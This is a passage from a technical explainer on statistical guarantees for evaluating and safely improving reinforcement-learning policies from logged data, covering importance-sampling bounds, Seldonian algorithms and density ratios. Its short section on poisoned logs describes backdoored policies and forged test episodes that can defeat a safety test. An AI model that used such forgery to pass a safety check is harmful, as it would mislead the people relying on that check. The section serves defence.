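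One solution is to choose a threshold c and replace every weighted return X above c with c. Weighted returns are never negative, so the truncated returns, Y = min(X, c), lie between 0 and c. Truncation cannot raise the expected value, so a lower bound on the expected value of Y is also a lower bound on the new policy's expected return.

The truncated returns lie between 0 and c, so the empirical Bernstein inequality applies. This is a concentration inequality that uses the variance observed in the data. With probability at least 1−δ, the new policy's average return is at least

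$$\bar{Y}\;-\;\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}\;-\;\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where Ȳ and V are the sample mean and sample variance of the truncated returns.

A high threshold c makes the last term large, while a low one removes too much of the average. On the mountain-car data, the best value was around 100, which makes the last term only about 0.009. The proof requires that c not depend on the returns in the formula, so Thomas and colleagues use a twentieth of the episodes to choose c and compute the bound from the rest.

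They compared four 95% lower bounds on the same data:

| Inequality | What the margin depends on | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Largest possible weighted return, divided by √n | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Sample variance, and the largest possible weighted return divided by n | −129,703 |
| Anderson | Whole observed distribution, including the largest observed return | 0.055 |
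| Thomas and colleagues | Sample variance after truncation, and the threshold divided by n | 0.154 |

Hoeffding's inequality and empirical Bernstein without truncation both gave lower bounds below zero, which are vacuous because a return can't be negative. Anderson's inequality gave a better bound but requires all the logs to come from a single behaviour policy. The truncated bound also works for logs from several policies.

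Thomas and colleagues' digital-marketing test shows roughly how much data their method needs. They fitted a simulator to records from a Fortune 50 company's website. A policy chose between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times per visitor. The old policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per episode and the new one about 0.086, a 12% improvement. With 2 million logged episodes, the 95% lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, just enough to show that it was better. With 5 million, the bound was 0.0803, whereas Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22.

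### Why the direction of the error matters

Truncation makes the estimate too low, so a lower bound on the chance of a safe episode stays valid. If that chance is at least L, the harm rate is at most 1−L. Truncation can only reduce L, so it can only raise this limit on harm.

Missing coverage has the same effect. If the new policy takes actions that the behaviour policy never took, the resulting episodes are absent from the logs and add nothing to the estimated chance of safety, as if they were all harmful. Thomas and colleagues prove that their lower bound therefore holds even without coverage.

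*The Certification Exponent* (Wang, 2026) proves that logs can show a new policy to be better than the old one only if it would still be better when every action missing from the logs had the worst possible outcome. In 40 randomly generated problems with missing actions, 26 of the new policies failed this condition, although 18 of those 26 were better than the old policy.

Applying the same treatment to harm scores is dangerous because truncation and missing coverage make the policy look safer than it is. Suppose an analyst weights the harm scores from 10,000 clean logs of the 50-decision controller and truncates them at 1. Using the same inequality as an upper bound, the analyst would conclude that the overheating rate is below about 0.09%, when the true rate is 0.22%.

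Weighting the safe episodes gives a valid but much weaker bound. The same clean logs would typically give a lower bound of about 90% on the chance of a safe episode, and so an upper bound of about 10% on the harm rate.

The argument requires that returns, including graded scores, are never negative. If returns can be negative, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) advises using a known lower limit to shift and rescale them before truncating, then converting the bound back to the original scale.

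Self-normalising the weights removes this protection. Analysts often divide the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This keeps the estimate between 0 and 1 and usually reduces its variance, but it also pulls the estimate towards the behaviour policy's score. With one logged episode, the weight cancels and the estimate is just the behaviour policy's score on that episode.

Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, warn that if the behaviour policy is better than the new one, the lower bound on the new policy's value can be too high. This matters little when only checking whether the new policy beats the old one, because a bias towards the old policy's value won't make a worse policy look better than the old one. It matters much more when the limit on harm is absolute.

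Clean logs are an extreme case, because if every logged episode is safe, the self-normalised estimate of the probability of safety is 100%, whatever the weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a general version of this failure for an outcome that occurs in every episode except those with the largest weights. If the sample is too small to include those episodes, the self-normalised estimate of the outcome's probability is very likely to be exactly 100%, even when the true probability is lower. Overheating fits this pattern, since it happens only in episodes that the new policy makes much more likely.

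### Estimators with less variance

An action can't affect anything that happened before it. Per-decision importance sampling uses this fact by weighting the reward at step t only by the actions up to step t:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_k|s_k)}{b(a_k|s_k)}\Big)r_t.$$

Early rewards then have much smaller weights. In a marketing test in his dissertation, Thomas combined a normalised version of this estimator with the truncated bound. From 100,000 episodes, he obtained a 95% lower bound of 0.447% on the new policy's click rate, compared with an observed rate of 0.432% for the old policy. The method suits this problem because clicks can come at any step. If an episode scores 1 only for reaching the end safely, all of the reward comes at the last step, so its weight is the same as before.

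Doubly robust estimators use a fitted model as well. With one decision, suppose a model predicts a harm score ĥ(s,a) for each state and action. The estimate for a logged episode is

$$\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s)\,\hat{h}(s,a')\;+\;\frac{\pi(a|s)}{b(a|s)}\big(h-\hat{h}(s,a)\big).$$

The first part is the model's prediction for the new policy. The second part corrects that prediction using the logged outcomes. The weight now multiplies only the model's error, so a good model gives a much more stable estimate. If the action probabilities are correct and the model comes from separate data, the estimate is unbiased however bad the model is.

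*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* extends this to many decisions by making a similar correction at each step. In a mountain-car test with up to 100 decisions and 5,000 episodes, this estimator was more accurate than ordinary or self-normalised importance sampling for all four target policies. But even with a perfect model of expected rewards, randomness in the world still causes variance, which the squared weights multiply. The paper proves that no unbiased estimator can remove this variance without extra assumptions about how the world works.

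The method also does little to estimate harms that the logs don't contain. A model fitted to logs without harm will usually predict no harm, and every correction will then be zero. In the controller example, the estimated overheating rate would be zero again.

Doubly robust scores can be negative, so truncating the final score would not always lower its average. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) therefore uses two kinds of truncated score, one for lower bounds and one for upper bounds.

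### Approximate intervals

Many analysts accept an approximate guarantee in exchange for a tighter bound. A t-based interval treats the average as roughly normal. The bootstrap repeatedly draws new datasets from the logged episodes, with replacement, and recalculates the estimate for each. A simple 95% lower bound is the 5th percentile of these estimates.

Hanna and colleagues call bootstrap bounds "semi-safe" because they aren't guaranteed to hold with a finite amount of data. They report that bootstrapping weighted returns had already needed only about a tenth as much data as exact inequalities, and that their own methods, which add a fitted model of the environment, needed even less. In their tests, error rates were mostly near or below the intended 5% but could exceed it when data was extremely scarce.

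Thomas measured the error rates of 95% lower bounds on simulated data with a long upper tail like that of weighted returns. Over a million trials with samples of 5 to 2,000, the bounds from exact inequalities made no errors. The t-based bound was too conservative on small samples, but its error rate approached 5% as the samples grew. A refined bootstrap's error rate was somewhat above 5% over most of the range of sample sizes.

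These results don't extend to harms that are missing from the logs. If no logged episode is harmful, every bootstrap resample would give a self-normalised estimate of 0% for the harm rate. For the controller with 50 decisions, 10,000 logs would contain no harmful episode 89% of the time, so an interval with a nominal error rate of 5% would be wrong at least that often.

### Bounds on the worst outcomes

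An average can hide rare disasters, even with graded scores. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, bound the whole distribution of returns instead. For any level ν, they estimate the chance that the new policy's return G is at most ν:

$$\hat{F}(\nu)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{G_i\le\nu\}.$$

This is a weighted average of zeros and ones, so the inequalities above apply. The method computes an interval at each of several levels and divides the error probability δ among them. A cumulative probability can't fall as ν rises, so the method can join the intervals into a band that contains the whole true curve with probability at least 1−δ.

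The worst curve that fits inside the band then gives a bound on any feature of the distribution. One such feature is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return in a worst fraction of episodes, such as the worst 5%. All the bounds hold at once because they come from the same band, so an analyst can examine several measures of risk without further correction.

Chandak and colleagues tested this on a simulator of type 1 diabetes treatment, a recommendation system and a navigation task. Bounds on CVaR took more data to tighten than bounds on the median, because few episodes fall in the tail. A bootstrap version gave much tighter intervals but lost the guarantee. The method still relies on importance weights, so its variance can grow exponentially with the horizon.

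The method can also allow for a new population if the analyst can assume a limit on how much the probability of an outcome falling below any given level would change. It then widens the band by that limit. Data from the old population can't confirm the assumption. In tests where users' interests drifted over time, bands that ignored the drift failed to contain the future distribution.

For one-decision problems, *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) gives bounds on the outcome distribution that don't require full coverage.

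### Bounds from betting

Many recent bounds come from an argument about gambling. Suppose a sceptic claims that the new policy's average return is at most m. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim, choosing a stake λ between 0 and 1/m before seeing each logged episode. After an episode with weighted return X, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

$$1+\lambda(X-m).$$

If the sceptic is right, none of these bets has a positive expected gain, so by Ville's inequality the gambler's wealth has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ. If the wealth reaches $20, the analyst can reject the sceptic's claim with an error probability of at most 5%. The lower bound on the return is the highest m that the analyst can reject.

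This method suits importance weights well because weighted returns are never negative. The gambler's wealth can't fall below zero, and a huge weight only adds to it, so the method doesn't need an upper limit on the weights. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) reports that a betting bound is often tighter than empirical Bernstein for such skewed data.

Betting bounds can also be anytime-valid, meaning they hold however often the analyst checks them. With an ordinary interval, a company that checks its logs every day and switches policy the first day the bound looks good enough will be wrong more often than δ. Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever wrongly reaching the threshold to δ, so the company can switch as soon as the bound reaches it.

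In *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022) develop such bounds for one-decision problems, including doubly robust versions. The bounds allow the behaviour policy to change as the data come in. They give the example of a trial in which most patients have a 1 in 5 chance of receiving a new treatment, but a small high-risk group has a 1 in 1,000 chance. When estimating the new treatment's effect, most of the weights are 5, but the largest is 1,000. A bound that scales with the largest possible weight would be very loose, so their bounds depend on the variance in the data instead.

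Another approach for one-decision problems reduces large weights gradually instead of cutting them off. The economics survey describes a 2024 method that smooths the weights logarithmically and gives bounds that analysts can use to select a policy as well as evaluate one.

Wang extends the betting argument to many decisions and finds that showing a new policy is better than the old one takes at least ln(1/δ)/K logged episodes on average. K is a KL divergence that measures how easily the logged data can be used to distinguish the real world from the most similar world in which the new policy is no better. K does not depend on the estimator, so a better weighting scheme or model cannot lower this minimum.

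Wang's method adds side bets on the logged actions, at the odds the behaviour policy gave them. These bets are fair, so they gain nothing on average, but they can offset losses caused by the varying weights. Doubly robust corrections are bets of this kind. On test problems that required memory of earlier events, the method typically needed 1.13 to 1.43 times the theoretical minimum number of episodes. Older bounds, including one in the style of Thomas and colleagues, needed 9 to 52 times more episodes or failed to reach a conclusion. The main method works only on problems small enough to list every possible episode, but Wang gives a less efficient version for larger ones.

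The 10% limit from truncated weights in the controller example can also be lowered. If 10,000 logs contain no overheating, the 3/n rule limits harm under the behaviour policy to 0.03% of episodes. At worst, the harm falls entirely in the 0.03% of episodes with the most "fast" choices, which the new policy favours most. Those episodes make up about 2.0% of the new policy's episodes, so its harm rate is at most about 2.0%. No valid method can give a lower limit from clean logs alone, because a machine that failed in exactly those episodes would still produce clean logs 5% of the time. Running the new policy itself for 10,000 episodes without overheating would give a limit of 0.03%.

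### When nobody recorded the action probabilities

All of these weighted bounds require the behaviour policy's action probabilities. A website that shows advertisements at random can log those probabilities. Hospital records usually show which treatment a doctor chose, but not how likely the doctor was to choose it. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) lists the need for known or logged probabilities as one of the main drawbacks of direct weighting.

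An analyst can estimate the probabilities from the logs, but the finite-sample guarantee then requires a separate bound on the estimation error. Errors multiply across decisions, so if every estimated probability is 1% too low, the weight of an episode with 200 decisions is more than seven times too high. The name "doubly robust" comes from this setting, where the estimate becomes accurate with enough data if either the model of outcomes or the model of action probabilities is correct. This property concerns unlimited data and does not give a bound for the logs at hand.

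Hanna and colleagues suggest that the only option may be to fit a model of the environment, run the new policy in it, and bootstrap the result. This doesn't require action probabilities. But if the true environment is outside the class of models that the method considers, the error can remain no matter how much data is collected, and the policy may look safer than it is.

If a doctor relied on something that the records leave out, such as how ill a patient looked, probabilities estimated from the records will be wrong. Chandak and colleagues show that their bounds remain valid if the system logged the true probability of each action when it acted. Even perfect records don't help if the behaviour policy always takes the same action in the same state, because the logs then contain no examples of the alternatives. A company that expects to evaluate new policies from its logs should therefore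 record the probability of every action and keep some randomness in its choices where that is safe.

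## What changes when the policy was chosen using the same logs?

A bound that is valid for a policy fixed in advance can fail for a policy chosen because it looked safe on the same logs. Suppose a team has 100 candidate policies, all unsafe, and tests each one at δ = 5%. Each candidate then has at most a 5% chance of passing by luck. If that chance is exactly 5% and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. A team that releases whichever candidate passes will almost certainly release an unsafe policy, even though each test has an error rate of only 5%.

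Tests on the same logs are rarely independent, because similar policies get similar scores. This can make the problem milder, but the team can't count on it. Thomas and colleagues note in the supplement to their 2019 paper that the chance of returning an unsafe policy can be as high as δ times the number of candidates, capped at 100%.

Reweighting adds another way for a policy search to overfit. For example, suppose a website chooses between two actions with equal probability, and either action harms 10% of visitors. Among 10,000 logged visitors, no two alike, about 1,000 are harmed. A flexible enough search can find a policy that repeats the logged action for the unharmed visitors and takes the other action for the harmed ones. The unharmed visitors then have a weight of 2 and the harmed ones a weight of 0, so the estimated chance of a safe visit is about 180%. Self-normalising the weights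 lowers the estimate to 100%, but the policy will still harm about 10% of new visitors. Researchers call this propensity overfitting, where "propensity" means the probability of a logged action.

### Paying for every candidate

The simplest fix is a union bound. The team tests each of the |Π| candidates at level δ/|Π| instead of δ, which keeps the chance of at least one error to at most δ, even if the tests are dependent. The team can then release any candidate that passes.

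The margins then contain ln(|Π|/δ) instead of ln(1/δ), which makes them wider. For clean on-policy episodes, the 3/n rule becomes 7.6/n with 100 candidates and 16.8/n with a million. This increase is acceptable for a list of candidates but, as with copied policies, usually far too large for a neural network.

PAC-Bayes bounds charge by how far the search moved instead of how many policies it could have reached. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) They treat a policy as a random mixture of fixed decision rules. The analyst chooses a starting mixture P before seeing the data, and the search then produces a new mixture Q. For scores between 0 and 1 from on-policy episodes, a standard version holds for every Q at once with probability at least 1−δ:

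$$R(Q)\;\le\;\hat R(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This looks like Hoeffding's bound with an added term for the KL divergence between Q and P. If P is spread evenly over |Π| rules and Q puts all its weight on one, that term is ln|Π|, the same as for a union bound. If Q is spread evenly over half of the rules, the term is only ln 2, about 0.7, however many rules there are. The guarantee covers the mixture, so it doesn't apply if the operator draws one rule from Q and uses it from then on.

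In *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees*, Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin (2022) apply this idea to reweighted logs of one-decision problems. They build P from the behaviour policy, so the penalty is smallest for policies close to it. They tested their bounds on four labelled datasets, turned into logs by having a behaviour policy guess labels and recording only whether each guess was right. The best of the new bounds guaranteed an improvement over the behaviour policy in every setting they tried, at δ = 5%, whereas an older PAC-Bayes bound never did.

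They also criticise the common shortcut of penalising policies for differing from the old one and tuning the size of the penalty on held-out logs. The penalty comes from a valid bound, but the guarantee no longer holds once the penalty is tuned. Tuning also means choosing among several policies using the same unreliable estimates that the penalty was meant to guard against.

For neural networks, *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) predicts that an older kind of bound, based on the size of the policy class, would be vacuous, and reports tighter bounds from a PAC-Bayes method. Many of these bounds contain a parameter λ that the analyst must fix before seeing the data, because choosing the λ that gives the tightest bound afterwards is another case of picking the best-looking result. *Refined PAC-Bayes Bounds for Offline Bandits* (Gouverneur, 2025) removes the parameter and gets bounds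 that shrink at the same rate as if the analyst could choose λ after seeing the data.

### Splitting the data

Another fix is to choose the policy using only some of the logs and test it on the rest. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, put a fifth of the logged episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set. Their algorithm searches the training set for a single candidate policy. It then computes a lower bound on the candidate's performance from the test set, using the importance-sampling methods described earlier. If the bound is at least as high as a baseline the user chose, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

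This works because the test episodes had no influence on the candidate. The policy can therefore be treated as fixed in advance when it is tested, so the original proof applies unchanged. UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* explains that the search can use any method, provided it never uses the test data.

Testing one candidate on four-fifths of the logs gives a tighter bound than testing three or more on all the logs with a union bound. However, the union bound lets the team choose among all the candidates that pass, while the split allows one attempt and leaves only a fifth of the logs for the search.

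The search therefore has to pick a candidate that is likely to pass. The 2015 algorithm uses the training set to predict the lower bound each policy would get from a test set of the planned size. Among the policies predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest estimated performance. With few episodes, this tends to produce policies that have very high estimated performance on the training set but fail the test.

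One remedy is to mix the candidate with the old policy. If the mixture is half and half and the old policy takes some action 40% of the time, the candidate must take it between 20% and 70% of the time. The algorithm can choose the mixing proportion by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the training set and checking on the rest. In the mountain-car problem, this reduced the data needed for a guaranteed improvement from 900 episodes to 400. UMass Amherst's tutorial takes a cruder approach and doubles the predicted margin during the search.

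### Seldonian algorithms

The 2015 method guards against only one kind of harm, a fall in the score that the policy is trying to raise. In 2019, Thomas and colleagues generalised it into the Seldonian framework, which lets users define harm separately from that score. The framework requires the high-probability guarantee defined earlier to hold for whatever policy the search returns, so the guarantee already accounts for choosing the policy using the same logs. Users can set several limits on harm, each with its own δ.

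Splitting the data is one way to build such an algorithm. Thomas and colleagues instead used a union bound in their type 1 diabetes experiment, because there were only 27 candidates to choose from.

The experiment used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for some animal trials. The policy calculates how much insulin to inject before a meal, using two adjustable numbers. One sets the dose for the carbohydrates in the meal, and the other sets the correction for the patient's current blood sugar. A doctor proposes a range for each number, and the patient uses a pair drawn at random from those ranges each day. Each candidate policy draws its pairs from a region that covers a quarter of the original one.

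This design makes the statistics unusually easy, and few logs of long episodes would be as informative. For any given candidate, the pair used on about a quarter of the recorded days fell within its region, so those days are direct trials of that candidate. The algorithm draws the pair once a day, so the weights don't multiply from meal to meal.

Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials with one simulated adult. They compared their Seldonian algorithm with one that used the same estimates but had no safety test, and picked the candidate with the best estimated score. Although that score penalised low blood sugar, the comparison algorithm often chose doses that made low blood sugar more common, while the Seldonian algorithm never did. With no errors in 200 trials, the 3/n rule puts the Seldonian algorithm's error rate below 1.5% for that patient and amount of data.

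The Seldonian algorithm sometimes found a new policy with one month of data, and always did with five months. The safety test caused little delay, since the Seldonian algorithm began to return new policies frequently at about 75 days of data, which is about when the comparison algorithm's choices became safe 95% of the time. In shorter experiments on all ten adults in the simulator, the Seldonian algorithm's error rate stayed well below 5%.

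"Safe" here means only that the new policy does not cause more low blood sugar than the initial one. The doctor's initial range included doses that caused it frequently, so a policy can meet this constraint and still be dangerous. The constraint also covers only the harm that the user specified, and the new policies often increased the time that the patient spent with high blood sugar. When Thomas and colleagues constrained that time instead, the algorithm returned "no solution found" in every trial. This was the right answer, because all 27 candidates either broke the constraint or lowered the overall score.

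The diabetes algorithm is also only "quasi-Seldonian", Thomas and colleagues' term for an algorithm that relies on a reasonable but false assumption. Its t-tests assume that averages follow a bell curve exactly, so δ is only an approximate limit on its error rate. Thomas and colleagues defend this choice by noting that medical research routinely uses such tests and that exact bounds can require an impractical amount of data.

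The approximation is more reasonable for this measure of harm than for the rare accidents discussed earlier. The score counts every minute that blood sugar is below the target, giving more weight to lower readings, so nearly every day provides some information. When the constraint counted only the time below the threshold for hypoglycaemia, the algorithm needed more data.

### Reusing the data without a split

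Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, use the same records to choose a policy and to test it. Their method, safe noisy policy learning, is for one-decision problems with known action probabilities, and it relies on a property called stability. A selection procedure is ε-stable if changing any one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. The choice made by a stable procedure can't closely fit chance patterns in one dataset, so testing that choice on the same data needs only a small correction.

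SNPL first computes a lower bound on how well each candidate policy meets the user's constraints. It adds random noise to the bounds and to the passing threshold, then shortlists a limited number of the candidates that pass. It computes new bounds without noise for the shortlisted policies and returns the best one whose bounds meet every constraint. If none does, it keeps the existing policy.

To keep the overall error probability at δ, the second round of tests must use a smaller one,

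$$\delta'=(\delta-\beta)\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{n\varepsilon^2}{2}-\varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{n\ln(2/\beta)}{2}}\Big),$$

where β is any number between 0 and δ. Cho and colleagues set δ = 10% and ε = 0.1/√n. With the best choice of β, δ′ is about 8.1%, so reusing the data costs very little. The union bound now has to cover a shortlist of at most 10 policies instead of the full set. In their main test the full set had 2,949 policies, and a union bound over all of them would make the main part of each margin nearly 40% wider.

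That test used data from a randomised trial of text messages at a large technology company. The aim was to retain more users without raising the cost of messages by more than 50%. Cho and colleagues repeatedly drew samples from about 13,000 records. With samples of 12,000 and exact bounds, SNPL found a new policy 99.3% of the time, compared with at most 34% for data splitting or a union bound over every candidate. SNPL made no errors in these tests. With approximate bounds and 500 records or fewer, one version of data splitting had an error rate of up to 44%.

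SNPL's advantage depends on having many candidates and faint effects. In a synthetic test with clearer effects and 2,500 candidates, it found a new policy only 20% of the time, compared with 54% for the union bound and 51% for the best split. The text-message study also still split its data once. Cho and colleagues had used most of the full trial's roughly 1.2 million records to construct the 2,949 candidates, and SNPL replaced only the second split, between choosing a candidate and testing it.

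### Do these tests mostly refuse?

An algorithm can meet its guarantee by never approving a new policy. With 50 logged episodes of mountain car, the exact version of the 2015 algorithm never changed the policy. A company might reasonably doubt that collecting data is worthwhile if the test nearly always returns "no solution found".

Thomas and colleagues reply that a shortage of data does not justify using a method without a guarantee. A policy is usually already in use, so if the algorithm refuses to return a new one, the user loses only the improvement it might have brought. Designers should also judge algorithms by how often they find a good policy, which rules out an algorithm that always refuses. The diabetes results show that a strict test can still be useful, though that problem had short episodes, few candidate policies and well-chosen logs.

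The reply is weaker when the existing policy does serious harm, because each refusal to replace it lets that harm continue. It fails when there is no existing policy and someone still has to decide. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not suit such cases.

### Testing again after a refusal

A team whose candidate fails will probably try another. If every candidate is unsafe and each gets a fresh test at δ = 5%, the chance that at least one passes in 20 attempts can be as high as 64%. Companies that retrain their advertising policies every day would reach 20 attempts within a month.

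The team can limit the overall error probability to δ by allowing the kth attempt an error probability of δ/(k(k+1)), since these add up to at most δ. If δ is 5%, the 20th attempt must be tested at about 0.012%, which requires roughly three times as many clean episodes as a test at 5%.

Reusing one test set is riskier, and how much riskier depends on what the team learns from each attempt. If the team learns only whether each candidate passed, and stops at the first pass, every earlier result must have been "fail". The team could therefore have written down its whole sequence of candidates before the first test, so a union bound over the number of attempts is enough, even though they all use the same data. If the test also reports a score, the team can adjust its candidates to raise that score, and the union bound would have to cover every candidate that any series of scores could have led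 to. Adding noise to the scores, as SNPL does, is one way to limit this.

The 2015 paper includes Daedalus, an algorithm for repeated improvement that discards its test set each time it adopts a new policy. Thomas and colleagues recommend a variant, Daedalus2, that adds new data to the old test set instead. They acknowledge that this biases later tests, because the old data influenced which policies ran next and therefore which candidates the search found. They expect the bias to be small compared with how conservative exact bounds are, but their proof covers Daedalus2 only until the first change of policy.

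Their experiments support this judgement. With a permitted error rate of 5%, Daedalus2 wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time in mountain car and never in the other two problems. One of those, a digital-marketing simulation, had only ten runs, so its lack of errors is weak evidence.

### Poisoned logs

All these repairs assume that the test data are genuine. *New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that learning systems often collect data from sensors and public applications, where attackers can insert fake records. The survey describes two kinds of defence: detecting poisoned data or corrupted models, and training in ways that limit the damage.

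Poisoning can be hard to see. In *Execute Order 66* (2022), attacks succeeded with tiny changes to the recorded states in a very small fraction of the training data, without changing the rewards. In *PNAct*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that attackers can also plant backdoors in policies trained under safety constraints and use them to cause unsafe actions. These attacks target training, and neither paper tests them against a held-out safety test.

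If an attacker poisons only the training set, the held-out test remains valid, because its validity doesn't depend on how the policy was chosen. But the poisoning could create a backdoor that responds only to a trigger absent from the test data. The policy's harm rate could then be as low as the test indicates until the attacker produces the trigger. The guarantee doesn't cover this, since it assumes that future situations come from the same source as the logged ones.

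Forged test data can defeat the test directly, and importance weights make this easier. In Thomas and colleagues' mountain-car example, the weights were truncated at about 100. An attacker who replaced 100 of the 100,000 logged episodes with successful ones at that maximum weight could raise the average weighted return by about 0.1, an increase of more than 50%. With unweighted scores between 0 and 1, the same number of forgeries could raise the average by at most 0.001.

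## Can ratios of state distributions avoid the exponential loss of data?

Ratios of state distributions can avoid the exponential loss of data if the recorded state contains everything about the past that affects future harm. Importance sampling multiplies one factor per decision, so its weights can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. A ratio of state distributions instead compares how often two policies visit a state, however they reach it. An analyst has to estimate these ratios from the logs, using assumptions that the analyst can sometimes refute from the logs but can't confirm.

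### Weighting single steps

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, proposed weighting each recorded step separately. Let d_π(s) be the share of its steps that the target policy spends in state s, and let d_b(s) be the same share for the behaviour policy. The density ratio is w(s) = d_π(s)/d_b(s). If c(s,a) is the harm done in one step, the target policy's average harm per step is

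$$C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_b}\Big[w(s)\,\frac{\pi(a|s)}{b(a|s)}\,c(s,a)\Big].$$

Each step's weight has only two factors, however long the episode is. Suppose the controller picks "fast" with probability 0.5 under the behaviour policy and 0.6 under the target policy, and the state records only the previous action. The target policy is in the state "last action fast" 60% of the time and the behaviour policy 50% of the time, so the density ratio there is 1.2. Picking "fast" again contributes another factor of 1.2, so no step has a weight above 1.44. The weight of a whole episode with 200 decisions can reach 1.2²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10¹⁵. Episode weights reduce 100,000 such logs to an effective sample size of about 39, while the variation in the step weights reduces the effective sample size by only about 7.5%.

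In an example from Liu and colleagues, an agent moves around a circle of positions, and the behaviour policy steps clockwise as often as the target policy steps anticlockwise. Both policies spend equal time at every position, so the density ratio is 1 everywhere, yet the variance of the episode weights grows exponentially.

Suppose that the controller can cause a fault only by picking "fast" twice in a row, and that every such step carries the same unknown risk. In 10,000 logged episodes of 200 decisions, the behaviour policy takes about 500,000 of these steps. If none of them caused a fault, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.0006% on the risk per step. The target policy takes about 72 such steps per episode, so its harm rate is at most about 0.043%. Running the target policy itself for 10,000 episodes without a fault would give a bound of 0.03%, which is hardly better.

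Without the assumption that only the last two actions matter, the same clean logs are consistent with a harm rate of about 27%. All of the harm could occur in the 0.03% of episodes with the most "fast" choices, and the target policy produces such episodes about 27% of the time. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from this assumption about the machine.

Density-ratio methods also estimate the average score per step, C(π), rather than the harm rate R(π), which is the chance that an episode contains a harmful step. If each harmful step scores 1 and every other step scores 0, then R(π) ≤ T·C(π), because the expected number of harmful steps is at least the chance that there is one. This bound is close when harmful steps are rare and isolated, but loose when one failure lasts for many steps.

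### The flow-balance equation

Nobody has observed d_π, so the ratio has to come from some property that the analyst can check on the logs. Liu and colleagues use the fact that, in the long run, a policy enters each state as often as it is in it:

$$d_\pi(s')=\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s)\,\pi(a|s)\,p(s'|s,a).$$

Writing d_π as w·d_b, and multiplying and dividing by b(a|s), gives

$$w(s')\,d_b(s')=\sum_{s,a}\big[d_b(s)\,b(a|s)\,p(s'|s,a)\big]\;w(s)\,\frac{\pi(a|s)}{b(a|s)}.$$

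The term in square brackets is how often the logs contain each transition. Dividing both sides by d_b(s') therefore turns the right-hand side into an average over logged steps:

$$w(s')=\mathbb{E}_b\Big[w(s)\,\frac{\pi(a|s)}{b(a|s)}\;\Big|\;\text{next state}=s'\Big].$$

The ratio at any state is the average, over the logged steps that led there, of the previous state's ratio times the action's ratio. This equation does not include the world's transition probabilities. In the controller example, every step into "last action fast" was a "fast" choice, whose ratio is 1.2. The ratios of the states before it average 1, so the equation gives the correct value of 1.2. Liu and colleagues prove that the true ratio is the only solution, up to a constant factor, if the target policy has a single long-run distribution and the behaviour policy visits every state.

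With a few hundred states, an analyst can solve these equations directly. If the state includes a temperature or a speed, each exact value probably occurs only once in the logs, so there is nothing to average. The remedy is to multiply by a test function f and average over all logged steps together:

$$L(w,f)=\mathbb{E}_b\Big[\Big(w(s)\,\frac{\pi(a|s)}{b(a|s)}-w(s')\Big)f(s')\Big].$$

For the true ratio, L is zero whatever f is. The estimate is the w whose worst imbalance over a chosen class F of test functions is smallest:

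$$\min_{w}\;\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\;L(w,f)^2.$$

The search also has to keep the average of w at 1, because a ratio of zero everywhere would balance perfectly.

The long-run average can be useless for measuring permanent harm. If a crashed robot stays crashed, any policy with some chance of crashing at every step eventually spends all its time crashed, whether that chance is 1% or 0.001%. Many methods therefore discount the future, so that step t counts in proportion to γᵗ for some γ below 1. This is equivalent to restarting the process with probability 1−γ after each step, and it adds a term for the starting states to the balance equation. But discounting gives less weight to late harms, which is a drawback in safety work. With γ = 0.99, a harm at step 200 counts only 13% as much as one at the start.

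Putting the step number into the state avoids both problems, but leaves fewer logged steps for each state. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) points out that even when a long-run average is the right target, it is a credible approximation only if the effect of the starting point fades quickly enough.

### Doing without the behaviour policy

Liu and colleagues' equations use b(a|s), which some logs, such as hospital records, usually lack. *DualDICE* (Nachum, Chow and colleagues, 2019) estimates the ratio without it. (DICE stands for "distribution correction estimation", and a family of later methods shares the name.) Its ratio is for state-action pairs, x(s,a) = d_π(s,a)/d_D(s,a), where d_D is the frequency of each pair in the logs, regardless of who produced the logs.

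The derivation starts from school algebra. For positive m, the expression ½mx² − nx is smallest at x = n/m. The density ratio is therefore the function x that minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[x(s,a)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}\big[x(s,a)\big].$$

The logs supply the first average. The second is over situations that the target policy would visit, and nobody has recorded those.

To replace the second average, think of x(s,a) as a payment at each step, and let ν(s,a) be the expected discounted total of all payments from that step onwards. Then x(s,a) = ν(s,a) − γE[ν(s′,a′)], where a′ is the target policy's choice in the next state. The average payment is (1−γ) times the expected total from the start, so

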